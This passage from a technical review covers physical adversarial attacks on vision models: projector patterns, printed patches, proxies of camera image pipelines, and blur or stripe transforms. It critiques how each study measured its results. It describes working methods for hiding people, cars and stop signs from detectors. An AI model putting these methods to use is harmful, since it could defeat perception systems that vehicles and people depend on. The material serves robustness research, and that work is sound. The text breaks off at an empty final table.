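No one appears to have repeated the print experiment with more images or other equipment. Later work on printed attacks has tried to avoid printing at every step. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks robot controllers with printed patches, prints and photographs a board of reference colours. It then trains a small network to predict how the camera will record each printed colour, and includes this network in the optimisation. This needs far fewer prints and provides a real gradient for colour changes, but the network only maps colours to colours, so it cannot represent blur or misalignment.

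*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) measures the range of colours the printer can produce and uses it as a constraint. It also documents four errors in its physical pipeline that produced plausible but wrong values without any warning. In one, the marker detector's default settings failed at the marker size the procedure had calculated. An in-loop attack that uses markers for cropping could have the same kind of error, and the straight-through estimator would then assign gradients to the wrong pixels.

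*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* uses a projector instead of a printer. It projects a patch onto an object, photographs it and updates the patch from the photograph. In one attack on the YOLOv3 detector, confidence in a toy-sized car was 0.16 with the projected patch and 0.96 with a printed sticker designed digitally. For a stop sign, it was 0 and 1.00. But the patches differed in medium as well as in how they were designed. Across the paper's experiments, the largest pixel change averaged 219 with projected patches and 49 with stickers, so part of the advantage may come from brighter, more conspicuous patches.

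## Projected light: digital attack plus compensation against optimisation through the projector

With a projector, the attacker can change a pattern of light in a fraction of a second instead of printing another sheet, which removes the main drawback of the printed in-loop attack. But the transform T is more complicated. The attacker chooses the projector's input image, the projector casts it onto a real scene, such as a ball on a table, and the classifier labels a photograph of the lit scene. T therefore turns a projector image into a photograph that may look nothing like it.

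This rules out the plain straight-through estimator, since a projector pixel lands at a different position in the photograph. Measuring the gradient directly is too slow. Huang and Ling used projector images of 256 by 256 pixels, so an attacker would have to change 196,608 values one at a time and take a photograph after each change. Their equipment took 500 photographs in three minutes, so a single gradient would take almost 20 hours. Attackers therefore usually build a model of the projector and camera. They can run it backwards to convert a finished digital attack into a projector image, or forwards inside the attack loop.

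### Digital attack plus compensation

The two-step baseline starts from a photograph I of the scene under plain grey light from the projector. The attacker computes a perturbation δ on this photograph, as in any digital attack, and then looks for the projector image x′ that would make the camera record I + δ:

x′ = C(I + δ)

C is an approximate inverse of T. It comes from projector compensation, a technique for making pictures look right on curved or coloured surfaces. To show a white letter on a red wall, for example, the projector has to send less red light than green or blue.

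Huang and Ling (2019), in *CompenNet++*, trained a network to compensate for a surface's shape and colours, using pairs of projector images and the photographs they produced. The first part, WarpingNet, moves each pixel of the photograph to its place in the projector's view. It applies a stretch and rotation, adds a smooth bend described by 76 numbers, and corrects what remains with a small network. The second part, CompenNet, adjusts the colours, using a photograph of the bare surface to account for its texture.

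The baseline is a form of attack-then-transform with a step in between that tries to cancel the transform. If C were exact and the projector could produce any photograph, the digital attack would lose none of its effect.

### Perturbations that no projector can produce

Some changes to the photograph are impossible to make with a projector. Suppose the camera records a pixel value of b + rp, where b comes from the room light, r is the most the projector can add at that point, and p is the projector's brightness from 0 to 1. Under grey light p is 0.5, so the attacker can darken a point as well as brighten it. The table shows what happens when a digital attack raises three pixels by 8.

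| Point in the scene | b | r | Reachable values | Value under grey light | Value wanted | Value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale wall | 60 | 120 | 60 to 180 | 120 | 128 | 128 |
| Dark cloth | 30 | 10 | 30 to 40 | 35 | 43 | 40 |
| Shadow | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 48 | 40 |

The dark cloth would need a brightness of 1.3, which exceeds the projector's maximum, and no brightness has any effect in the shadow. Even a perfect inverse could not produce the value needed in either place.

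How much weaker an attack is when it is compensated for the projector afterwards, rather than optimised through it, depends on the digital attack. Suppose the classifier's loss is nearly linear, the attacker has an L-infinity budget, and each projector value affects only one pixel value in the photograph. The best pattern then moves every pixel value in the direction of its gradient's sign, as far as the budget and the projector allow. Clipping a digital sign perturbation to the reachable range gives this pattern, so optimising through the projector would not improve the attack, although it is still weaker than on the digital file. An attack that stops as soon as the digital image fools the classifier is much more likely to fail after clipping, because it leaves no margin for the changes the projector can't reproduce. When the loss is not close to linear, the best change to a reachable pixel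 also depends on which other pixels can change.

### PCNet and the alternating search

SPAA, Huang and Ling's attack, replaces the real projector and camera with PCNet, a proxy model that predicts the photograph from the projector image. Because PCNet is differentiable, the attacker can compute the loss on the predicted photograph and backpropagate it to the projector image. CompenNet++ maps in the opposite direction, from photograph to projector image. Attackers use proxies similar to PCNet for camera processing.

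PCNet also has two parts. The first, WarpingNet, moves the projector image into the camera's view. A mask then sets the projector's direct light to zero wherever an object blocks it. To make this mask, Huang and Ling photographed the scene under two shifted checkerboard patterns and separated direct light from light that had bounced off other surfaces. The second part, ShadingNet, predicts the colours from the photograph under grey light, the masked projector image, and the product of the two, which roughly estimates how the surface reflects the pattern.

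The mask keeps the search away from most impossible perturbations. A projector pixel whose light never reaches its point in the scene has no effect on the predicted photograph, so its gradient is zero.

Huang and Ling trained a separate PCNet for each scene on 500 pairs of images, which took about 6.5 minutes on three graphics cards. They then started from a plain grey projector image and repeated these steps 50 times for a targeted attack:

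1. Predict the photograph with PCNet and measure its distance d from the photograph under grey light.
2. If the target class has a probability below 0.9, or d is below a chosen threshold, take a step of length 2 that raises this probability.
3. Otherwise, take a step of length 1 that reduces d.
4. Clip the projector image to its valid range.

The attack returns the successful image with the smallest d. With a threshold of 5, an image with d = 3 and a target probability of 0.95 still gets a stronger perturbation, although it already fools the classifier in simulation. At d = 6 and a probability of 0.97, the search makes the pattern fainter. If the probability then falls to 0.88, the search strengthens the pattern again. The threshold is a minimum size for the perturbation, unlike ε, which is a maximum. This minimum gives the attack a margin for errors in PCNet. Huang and Ling also tried minimising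 a weighted sum of the two goals, but this worked less well than alternating between them.

SPAA also computes its steps differently from BIM and PGD. It divides the gradient by its Euclidean length instead of taking its sign, so projector pixels with larger gradients change more.

### Success and visibility in 13 scenes

Huang and Ling compared SPAA with the two-step baseline in 13 scenes and on three ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. In each scene, they ran ten targeted attacks and one untargeted attack per classifier. The table averages the results over the three classifiers. The visibility measures compare real photographs. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images. ΔE is the CIEDE2000 colour difference, which approximates how different two colours look.

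| Attack | Targeted success | Untargeted success | L2 | ΔE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital attack plus CompenNet++ | 31.5% | 94.9% | 7.56 | 2.76 | 0.946 |
| SPAA, threshold 5 | 61.3% | 94.9% | 6.40 | 2.70 | 0.937 |
| SPAA, threshold 7 | 81.0% | 100% | 7.84 | 3.31 | 0.903 |
| SPAA, threshold 9 | 87.2% | 100% | 9.65 | 4.00 | 0.870 |
| SPAA, threshold 11 | 89.7% | 100% | 11.52 | 4.65 | 0.841 |

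The fairest comparison is with SPAA at a threshold of 5, because its visibility was close to the baseline's, with slightly lower L2 and ΔE values and a slightly worse SSIM. Its targeted success rate was almost twice the baseline's, and it was higher on every classifier: 41.5% against 20.0% on Inception v3, 73.1% against 40.8% on ResNet-18, and 69.2% against 33.8% on VGG-16. Each method succeeded in 37 of 39 untargeted attacks at this threshold, so the untargeted task was too easy to separate them. At a threshold of 7, SPAA had a similar L2 to the baseline but was more visible by ΔE and SSIM.

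According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally cannot see a ΔE below 1, notice one between 1 and 2 on close inspection, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance. Every row of the table falls in the last range, so the word "stealthy" in SPAA's full name needs some qualification. Texture in a real scene may hide some of the change, but Huang and Ling did not test this with human observers.

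The L2 values also cannot be compared directly with an ordinary pixel budget. Huang and Ling report L-infinity values of about 5 to 10, only slightly below the L2 values. For a pattern that covers much of a photograph, the two norms could plausibly be this close only if they computed both at each pixel and averaged over the image. An L-infinity value of 5 in their results is therefore a typical change, whereas ε = 5 would cap the change at every pixel.

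### How much of the gap comes from the arrangement

Huang and Ling's baseline used PerC-AL as its digital attack, not BIM or PGD. Zhao and colleagues designed PerC-AL to keep the colour distance ΔE small. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports their finding that controlling this distance allows numerically larger perturbations to remain imperceptible. SPAA minimised L2 instead, so the two attacks differed in how they measured visibility as well as in when they accounted for the projector.

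PerC-AL normally stops when the image only just fools the classifier, and such images failed after projection. Huang and Ling therefore set a minimum confidence for PerC-AL, as they did for SPAA. They do not mention applying SPAA's minimum perturbation size to PerC-AL, though raising that minimum from 5 to 7 increased SPAA's targeted success by 20 percentage points.

CompenNet++ was also less suited to the scenes than PCNet. It had the same training images, but it was built for smooth surfaces and has no mask for blocked light. In one scene with a bucket, the digital attack put part of its pattern in the bucket's shadow, where the projector could not reproduce it. CompenNet++ also produced a blurred, bucket-shaped projector image that left large dark marks on the real bucket. A better inverse might have avoided the dark marks, but it could not have reproduced the pattern in the shadow.

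A cleaner baseline would use PCNet for both attacks. The attacker would compute δ with SPAA's own loss on the photograph, then search for the projector image whose predicted photograph is closest to I + δ. Any remaining gap between this two-step attack and end-to-end optimisation would come from ignoring the projector when computing δ. By the general inequality, the best end-to-end result under PCNet could not be worse than the two-step result at the same visibility limit, but Huang and Ling's experiment does not show how large the gap would be.

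They also tested a method that projects and photographs each candidate pattern instead of modelling the projection. It searches without gradients and originally changed a single projector pixel. Even with a block of 41 by 41 pixels, it never reached the target class and succeeded in only 15.4% of untargeted attacks. It took 33 minutes for three classifiers, while SPAA took 10 minutes, including training PCNet.

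### PGD with a calibrated colour model

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, introduced OPAD, an attack that combines PGD with a simpler model of the projector and camera. For each point in the scene, the model predicts the camera's red, green and blue values g from the projector's input f:

g = V·M(f) + b

M describes how the projector's brightness responds to its input. V is a 3×3 matrix of the effect of each projected colour on each camera colour, and b is the room light. V and b vary across the scene because surfaces such as a white page and a dark cover reflect light differently. Calibrating the model takes six photographs, compared with 500 for PCNet.

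OPAD runs PGD on the photograph and enforces the projector's limits after every step. It converts the desired photograph into a projector image, clips it to the valid range, and uses the model to predict the photograph that the clipped image would produce. OPAD therefore computes the next gradient on a photograph that, according to the model, the projector can produce. Without this correction, a single FGSM step on a cardigan produced colours that the projector could not create.

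This correction is not always the exact projection that defines PGD, because the camera's colour channels can overlap. For example, suppose there are two channels, projector values range from 0 to 1, the first camera value equals the first projector value plus half the second, and the second camera value equals the second projector value. A photograph with values (0.7, 1.2) would need projector values of (0.1, 1.2). Clipping these to (0.1, 1) produces a photograph with values (0.6, 1), but the closest reachable photograph is (0.7, 1), from projector values of (0.2, 1).

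The colour model treats each point separately, so it cannot represent blur. Gnanasambandam and colleagues compensated by averaging the gradient over blocks of pixels, often 4 by 4 or 8 by 8, and changing all the pixels in a block by the same amount. Blur affects these coarser patterns less. In the two-pixel example, full averaging left equal changes to both pixels intact.

To test the calibration, they tried to make VGG-16 classify a real book as each of 15 target classes, using 20 PGD steps. For comparison, they adapted Nguyen and colleagues' projector attack on face recognition, which applies one colour correction to the whole scene. They gave it the same loss, so the colour model was the only difference. OPAD succeeded for 10 targets and the global correction for 3. The PGD steps were probably Euclidean instead of sign-based, because the limit was set to 1, and an L-infinity limit of 1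 would not restrict the perturbation on the 0 to 1 scale.

The comparison is small but fairly convincing for this book. OPAD succeeded for all three targets that the global correction reached and for seven that it did not. If the methods were equally good and the targets independent, all seven differences would favour OPAD about one time in 128. But the tests used only one object, one scene and one network, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other objects.

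Both attacks modelled the projector in some way, so the result concerns how accurate the model is. A global correction can be right on average but wrong at almost every point. In the three-point example, the projector can add 120 to the pale wall and 10 to the dark cloth. To add 4 to each pixel, a correction based on the average of 65 would raise the projector's brightness by 0.062, but the wall would change by 7.4 and the cloth by 0.6.

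PCNet's results show why a single accuracy figure can mislead. On 200 colourful test patterns, its predictions differed from the real photographs by an average L2 of 10.46, which is larger than most SPAA perturbations, yet the attack often worked. PCNet may have been more accurate on the adversarial patterns, which were much closer to grey than the test patterns. Removing the mask and the rough shading estimate increased the error to 11.95, but Huang and Ling give no success rates for that version.

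An accurate model cannot compensate for a surface that responds poorly to projected light. In a separate test, OPAD succeeded in 31 of 64 targeted attacks, and success depended mainly on the object: 16 of 16 attacks worked on a cardigan, 8 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. Results varied much less between the two networks (17 and 14 of 32) and between the Euclidean and L-infinity limits (16 and 15 of 32). Gnanasambandam and colleagues explain that a projector can produce only a narrow range of colours on shiny or saturated surfaces. A researcher who tests only a cardigan could therefore greatly overestimate how well a projector attack works.

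### When the camera moves

PCNet learns the view from one camera position, and a pattern optimised for that view may fail from another. *CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten scenes from the original position, at angles of 15° and 30° to either side, and at two other focal lengths. SPAA succeeded in 64.68% of untargeted tests, and the paper's own attack, which uses one pattern against three classifiers, succeeded in 82.02%.

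Much of this gap probably isn't due to camera position. Li and colleagues say SPAA attacked each classifier separately, which should favour it. But SPAA's success rate of 68.73% at one setting cannot come from the 210 combinations of ten scenes, seven views and three classifiers. It fits 433 successes out of 630, as if they had tested each of SPAA's three patterns on all three classifiers. SPAA's rate would then include failures against classifiers that the pattern had not targeted. Li and colleagues also weighted the gradient towards the regions that matter most to the classifiers, to make the pattern more robust to camera movement. Removing this weighting left the average success rate at 82.02% but made the pattern somewhat more visible.

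*VIPA* (Han, Deng and Huang, 2026) gives clearer evidence by fitting the model to many views. It replaces PCNet with a three-dimensional model of the scene made of many small, soft-edged discs, each with its own position, colour and roughness, fitted to photographs from 18 viewpoints. The attack averages its loss over these viewpoints at every step, much as EOT averages over random transforms. On five scenes, with 20 new viewpoints per scene, SPAA succeeded in 58.33% of untargeted and 7.22% of targeted tests, while VIPA succeeded in 74.89% and 32.00%. A version of VIPA that attacked one classifier at a time, like SPAA, reached 67.11% and 21.78%, so part of the full method's advantage came from attacking three classifiers together.

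Han and colleagues then varied only the number of viewpoints in the attack loop, using three other scenes:

| Viewpoints per step | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

This isolates the benefit of averaging better than the comparison with SPAA, because the scene model and the attack stayed the same. The patterns became slightly more visible as the number of viewpoints rose (ΔE went from 1.45 to about 1.62 in the untargeted tests), so a small part of the gain may come from stronger perturbations. VIPA still has trouble with dark surfaces and complex shapes such as leafy plants, and even a slight movement of the object can misalign the pattern.

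### Learning the pattern on the physical object

PAPLA, the projector method in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, updates the patch using photographs of the real projection instead of a model of the projector. The attacker therefore does not have to predict shadows or surface colours.

The paper compares PAPLA only with printed stickers, so it does not test patches that are learned digitally and then projected. In preliminary tests, digital patches lowered the average confidence of two object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66 when applied to image files, but only to 0.90 when printed as stickers. With a PAPLA patch on a potted plant, three detectors had confidences of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.41, compared with 0.96, 0.71 and 0.70 with a sticker.

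The projected patches were also more conspicuous than the stickers, perhaps partly because the projector's light spread beyond the patch. Projecting the digitally designed patches with the same projector, and with a similar overall change, would separate the effect of physical learning from that of projected light.

PAPLA has the same physical limits as the model-based attacks. On cups that differed only in colour, it reduced the detector's confidence by 100% for white, light grey and yellow cups, but by only 45% for a blue one. In 81 tests on a toy-sized car, the median reduction was about 30% with a 6,000-lumen projector, 9% with a 3,000-lumen one and 7% with an 1,800-lumen one, although the differences between projectors were not statistically significant.

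Distance appeared to have a much larger effect. The median reduction rose from 0.65% at half a metre to 76.53% at 1.5 metres. The paper presents this as better performance at a distance, but the detector could not find even the clean car beyond 1.5 metres. The attack may have worked best at 1.5 metres because detection was already close to failing there.

Outdoors, PAPLA hid a parked car completely and lowered the confidence for a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. The confidence fluctuated between updates because the photographs changed even when the patch did not. The final reading is therefore a weak measure of how reliably the finished patch works.

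## Camera processing: PGD through a learned copy of the image pipeline

A camera's image signal processor (ISP) turns the sensor's raw readings into a colour picture before the classifier receives it. This processing can weaken, reshape or amplify an adversarial perturbation. Attacks through a printer or projector treat the ISP as one part of the physical transform T. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, attacked it separately. They trained a network to imitate the ISP, connected that network to the classifier, and ran PGD through both to find a perturbation of the raw image.

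### From raw readings to a colour picture

Each point on a camera sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour. The usual arrangement, the Bayer pattern, repeats a block of one red, two green and one blue point. Phan and colleagues describe the typical steps that follow:

1. White balance scales the readings so that white objects look white.
2. Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at each point from its neighbours.
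3. Denoising smooths out random variation.
4. Colour and tone correction adjusts the colours and brightness of the whole picture.
5. Compression stores the result, for example as a JPEG.

The order varies, and some chips denoise before demosaicing. *FreqAdapt*, a 2026 paper on detecting objects in raw images, notes that such a sequence can accumulate errors and lose information.

Demosaicing alone can reverse the direction in which an attacker should change a reading. In the simplest method, raising a green reading by 8 raises the green value by 8 at that point and by 2 at each of its four nearest neighbours. The gradient for the reading is therefore the gradient at its own point plus a quarter of the sum of the gradients at the neighbours. If the gradient at the point is 0.1 and the neighbours' gradients sum to −0.6, the total is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. An attacker who ignores demosaicing would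 use only the 0.1 and raise the reading, even though lowering it increases the loss.

This step is easy to differentiate, but a complete hardware processor is not, because manufacturers keep the design secret and operations such as rounding have no useful gradient. An attacker who owns the chip can still feed it raw images and read the output, but measuring the gradient one value at a time is even slower than with a projector. Phan and colleagues needed three seconds per image, so a single gradient over their sensor's 2.3 million readings would take 80 days. Methods that estimate gradients from fewer queries still need a few thousand per image, which would take hours.

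### Why an accurate copy can give poor gradients

The proxy model applies simple demosaicing, then a U-Net, a network that maps one image to another. Phan and colleagues trained it on 4,200 images to minimise the average absolute difference between its output and the real processor's. Like PCNet, the projector proxy, it learns to match pixel values, but for PGD it must match how those values change with the input.

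The two-pixel example shows how a proxy can fit its training images perfectly and still give the attacker a misleading gradient. Suppose the real processor replaces both pixels with their average, and the two pixels are equal in every clean training image. A proxy that copies its input would have no training error, but its gradient would lead the attacker to choose (ε, −ε), which the real processor averages away. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are not always equal, but they are usually similar, so clean images provide little information about how a processor treats small, sharp differences.

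Phan and colleagues corrected this with a local proxy, trained around the particular images they wanted to attack:

1. Run PGD through the first proxy, towards a random class and with a randomly chosen budget.
2. Feed the perturbed raw image to the real processor and record the output.
3. Repeat this several times for each image.
4. Continue training the proxy on these new pairs.

In the example with ε = 8, the first proxy leaves (108, 92) unchanged, while the real processor turns it into (100, 100). The proxy is off by 8 at each pixel, and training on this pair pushes it towards averaging. PGD perturbations are especially useful here because they are the changes whose effect the first proxy is most likely to overestimate.

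In one test, the first proxy predicted that a perturbed image of a snowbird would be classified as a Shetland with 83% confidence, but the real pipeline still gave "snowbird". With the local proxy, the predicted confidence was 91% and the actual confidence was 89%. Across the test images, the local proxy raised the success rate on both hardware processors by more than 12 percentage points at every budget. Some of this gain may come from the extra training on the target images rather than from perturbing them. Further training on clean copies of the same images would have separated the two effects.

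### Success on four processors

Phan and colleagues displayed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor, photographed them and added the perturbations to the raw files, so the attack needs access to the data between the sensor and the processor. They tested two hardware processors, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71, and two simple software ones. The first software processor only balanced the colours and demosaiced the image. The second also applied a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges. The classifier was a ResNet-101 they had adapted to the processors' output.

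Each attack targeted a random class and took 30 steps of size 50, with ε = 2,000 on a 16-bit scale. In the table, the figure for the processor under attack is the share of images classified as the target class. The other figures count any misclassification, which is easier to achieve.

| Attack computed for | Myriad 2 | Mali C71 | Bilateral filter | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
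| Mali C71 | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Bilateral filter | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

An attack fitted to one processor therefore usually fails on another, even with the same sensor and classifier. The exception is that perturbations computed through the bilateral filter nearly always worked without it, although those computed without it often failed when it was present. Similarly, in the two-pixel example, (ε, ε) gains ε with or without full averaging, while (ε, −ε) works only without it.

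These results are not comparable with ordinary PGD at 8/255, although the budget of 2,000 is about the same share of the full range. Tone correction usually brightens dark areas, which enlarges changes there. With a typical gamma curve (an exponent of 1/2.2), a change of 2,000 shifts a reading at 1% of the range by about 28/255 in the finished picture, and a reading at 50% by about 5/255. The algorithm Phan and colleagues print also clips images to the valid range but not to ε, so some readings may have exceeded the budget unless the code differed.

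### Fooling one camera and sparing the others

Phan and colleagues also deliberately made perturbations that worked on only one processor. If f is the pipeline under attack and f₁, f₂ and so on are the others, the attacker minimises

L(f(x + δ), t) + Σ L(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))

where L is the cross-entropy loss. The first term pushes f towards the target class t, and the second keeps the other pipelines' predictions as they were for the clean image. Every pipeline has its own local proxy. Alternating between a step on each term worked better than minimising their sum.

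Success rates on the intended processor ranged from 92.2% to 98.2%, while at most 4.8% of images fooled any other processor. Between 87.6% and 92.1% of attacks also met a stricter criterion, that the prediction for every other pipeline stay the same and its confidence change by less than 0.15. Testing an image on a second camera may therefore fail to reveal an attack on the first.

### Lenses, and the attack without a camera model

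In a separate experiment, Phan and colleagues perturbed the picture on the monitor, so the perturbation passed through the lens and sensor too. The proxy modeled every step from the displayed picture to the processor's output. They used the Mali C71 with two lenses, a commercial Fujinon and a plastic three-element design called a Cooke triplet. The perturbation budget was 20/255, larger than usual because photographing the monitor weakens the perturbation.

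| Attack | Lens under attack | Reached target class | Misclassified with the other lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fujinon | 96.7% | 41.4% |
| Ordinary | Cooke triplet | 95.9% | 34.3% |
| Sparing the other lens | Fujinon | 90.7% | 4.5% |
| Sparing the other lens | Cooke triplet | 91.5% | 5.2% |

On the Cooke triplet, with the same optimiser and budget, the attack's success rate was 0.1% without the camera model and up to 95% with it. This directly compares attack-then-transform with end-to-end optimisation, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

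However, the gap does not show that the baseline was harmless, because Phan and colleagues do not report how often it caused errors other than the targeted one. A targeted success rate of 0.1% is about what random guessing would achieve. The end-to-end attack also benefited from training its local proxy on photographs of perturbed versions of the same images.

Phan and colleagues also tested a classifier that Xie and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. The digital attack by Xie's group had succeeded on 26.6% of images, while the attack through the camera succeeded on up to 58.2%. Both used ε = 16/255, but the camera attack applied this limit on the monitor, and the camera's processor amplified the perturbation beyond it. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not disprove the classifier's robustness at 16/255.

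### One patch for six cameras

An attacker who does not know the victim's camera can optimise an attack over many image-processor settings. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, trained a proxy for the image processor with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and denoising. They used it to optimise a patch that hides a person from the YOLOv5 detector, and after every 20 steps on the patch, they took 20 steps to find the settings that weakened it most.

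With each of two cameras and four phones, the researchers took 20 photographs of a person carrying the patch. The patch, which was optimised for the worst settings, hid the person in 95.8% of photographs. A patch optimised over randomly sampled settings, as in EOT, hid the person in 68.3%, which was no better than the 70.0% for a patch optimised without the proxy.

The advantage almost disappeared when Wei and colleagues compressed the photographs with JPEG as a possible defence. Compression made the two weaker patches much more effective, and the three patches succeeded in 93.3%, 90.8% and 89.2% of cases respectively. The test used only one patch per method, so repeating the optimisation might change the differences.

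*Adversarial RAW*, a 2022 paper, used a proxy to alter a raw image so that the finished picture shows something else after resizing. The proxy was trained on ordinary pairs of raw and finished images, and the attack worked on the real processor. Producing a particular picture may not require gradients as accurate as those needed to fool a classifier with a small perturbation.

### Raw conversion as a defence

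Camera processing can also serve as a defence. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, convert each incoming picture I′ to an estimated raw image and then back to a finished picture. One network, F, estimates the raw image. A learned processor, G, and an ordinary software processor, S, each turn it into a picture, and the classifier receives a weighted average:

I = 0.7 · G(F(I′)) + 0.3 · S(F(I′))

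G removes much of the perturbation, and S preserves fine detail. S is non-differentiable, which the designers intended as an obstacle to attackers. They trained F and G on 20,000 pairs of raw and finished photographs, without any adversarial examples.

The main tests were attack-then-transform, with attacks computed on the classifier alone. At ε = 4/255, a ResNet-101 with the defence classified 66.17% of ImageNet pictures correctly under PGD and 63.01% under BIM. With JPEG compression as the defence instead, it classified 21.74% and 8.5% correctly. The paper's supplement describes both attacks as starting from the original image, so the PGD and BIM results probably differ because the attacks used different settings.

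Zhang and colleagues did test attackers who knew about the conversion, but only in part:

| Attack | Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone | G and S | 66.17% |
| PGD through F and G | G only | 1.83% |
| PGD through F and G | G and S | 63.97% |
| BPDA | G and S | 14.28% |
| BPDA | G and S, randomised | 38.85% |

PGD through the conversion defeated the defence almost completely when every step was differentiable. Adding S, a non-differentiable component, restored accuracy to nearly 64%, which Zhang and colleagues present as a benefit of non-differentiability. But their attack ignored S. BPDA, which replaces a missing gradient with an approximation, reduced accuracy to 14.28%, so much of the apparent robustness came from blocking the gradient.

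The randomised version adds noise and repeats the conversion a random number of times. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes an accurate proxy hard to build. They do not say which approximation BPDA used or whether it averaged gradients over the random choices, as EOT does, so 38.85% is an upper limit on robust accuracy. They do not report an attack with a local proxy for S, although Heide had co-written the paper that introduced the technique. S is ordinary software, so an attacker could collect training pairs from it far more quickly than from a camera.

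The main results table reports the original defence's accuracy under ordinary attacks (66.17% for PGD) but the randomised version's accuracy under BPDA. The randomised version's accuracy under the same PGD attack was 59.03%.

### PGD through a purifier

In a July 2026 study of shared vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs a copy of the victim's preprocessing. They ran PGD through a substitute, a diffusion-based purifier called DDIM with only three denoising steps, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on eight other defences. The attack took 40 steps of 1/255 at ε = 4/255 and averaged each gradient over five random runs of the purifier.

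The table gives error rates for five of the eight defences. DCDefense and SSNI are diffusion-based purifiers from 2025, and DiffPure is an older one.

| Defence | Clean images | PGD on classifier alone | PGD through a mean filter | PGD through DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 100.0% | 94.2% |
| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
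| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

Over the eight defences, the average error was 16.5% for PGD on the classifier alone and 79.5% for PGD through DDIM. (The paper's averages, 25.7% and 80.4%, include the undefended classifier.) Against DiffPure, PGD on the classifier alone caused hardly more errors than purification did on clean images, so a researcher who used only that attack would have concluded that the defence worked.

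The choice of substitute mattered as much as including one. Perturbations computed through a mean filter rarely survived the diffusion-based purifiers in the table, while those computed through DDIM also survived the mean filter. The bilateral filter produced the same asymmetry in the camera experiment. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak purifier lets the attack rely on details that a stronger one removes.

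DiffBreak, a 2025 attack, also optimises through a diffusion purifier, but it limits perceptual distance (LPIPS) instead of the change at each pixel. With this limit set to the DDIM attack's average LPIPS distance, it caused errors on 59.1% of images across the eight defences. In all these tests, the attacker knew the exact classifier behind the purifier. Keeping only the preprocessing secret therefore gave little protection, but the tests don't show how well the attack would work if the classifier were secret too.

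## Optimising the parameters of the transform itself: blur, interference and scene changes

An attacker can also adjust only the transform, for example the direction and strength of a blur or the position of a lamp. The attack then has a handful of variables instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values. If the attacker can differentiate the transform with respect to its settings, PGD works almost as it does on pixels.

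### PGD on a few physical settings

Write T(x; θ) for the image that the model receives when the transform has settings θ. The attacker maximises J(T(x; θ), y) over a plausible range Θ by repeating

θ ← Clip_Θ{ θ + α · sign(∇_θ J(T(x; θ), y)) }

By the chain rule, the gradient for one setting θⱼ adds up its effects on every pixel:

∂J/∂θⱼ = g₁ · ∂T₁/∂θⱼ + … + gₙ · ∂Tₙ/∂θⱼ

Here g is the gradient of the loss at the transformed image, and Tᵢ is pixel value i of that image.

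In the two-pixel example, the pixels start at 100 and 120, the score is 3x₁ − 2x₂, and each output keeps a share a of its own pixel and takes the rest from the other. The score after the blur is 160 − 100a, so its gradient with respect to a is −100. Suppose a can range from 0.6 to 1. An attacker who starts without blur, at a = 1, and takes steps of 0.15 moves a to 0.85, 0.70 and then 0.55, which the clip raises to 0.6. The score rises from 60 to 100. If the pixels start at 120 and 100 instead, the score is 60 + 100a, and any blur lowers it. The gain from optimising the blur therefore depends on the pixel values already in the picture, whereas a pixel attack without blur gains 5ε in both cases.

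Clamping each setting to its own range is an exact projection, as it is for pixels under an L-infinity budget. A limit on the total length of a blur's shift would instead require scaling down the horizontal and vertical amplitudes together, as under a Euclidean budget.

### Simulated camera shake and sensor stripes

FADE, an attack that Bouzidi and colleagues published in April 2026, applies this method to multi-object trackers. These networks follow pedestrians through a video and are meant to give each person the same identity throughout. The trackers in the study carry a vector for each person from frame to frame. One of FADE's two objectives, memory corruption, makes a person's vectors in consecutive frames dissimilar and shrinks them towards zero. The other, flooding, creates false tracks until the tracker has no room for real ones.

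To simulate camera shake, the attack shifts the frame to ten positions along one cycle of a sine wave and averages the copies. Its settings are the horizontal amplitude, the vertical amplitude and the phase. With a horizontal amplitude of 10 pixels and no vertical movement, the shifts are 0, ±5.9 and ±9.5 pixels, each used twice. Four of the ten copies are therefore close to the extremes, which produces a double edge instead of an even smear. The second simulation adds up to 20 horizontal stripes of false colour, and PGD adjusts the row and width of each.

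The main measure is HOTA, a tracking score from 0 to 100. It is the geometric mean of detection accuracy (whether the tracker finds the people) and association accuracy (whether it keeps their identities), averaged over several levels of required overlap. If a tracker finds one person perfectly in 100 frames but assigns a new identity halfway through, detection accuracy is 100, association accuracy is 50, and HOTA is about 71.

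The table shows HOTA for MOTR, one of the five trackers, on a sample of videos from the MOT17 dataset. The attacks used the memory-corruption objective.

| PGD steps | Blur | Stripes |
|---|---|---|
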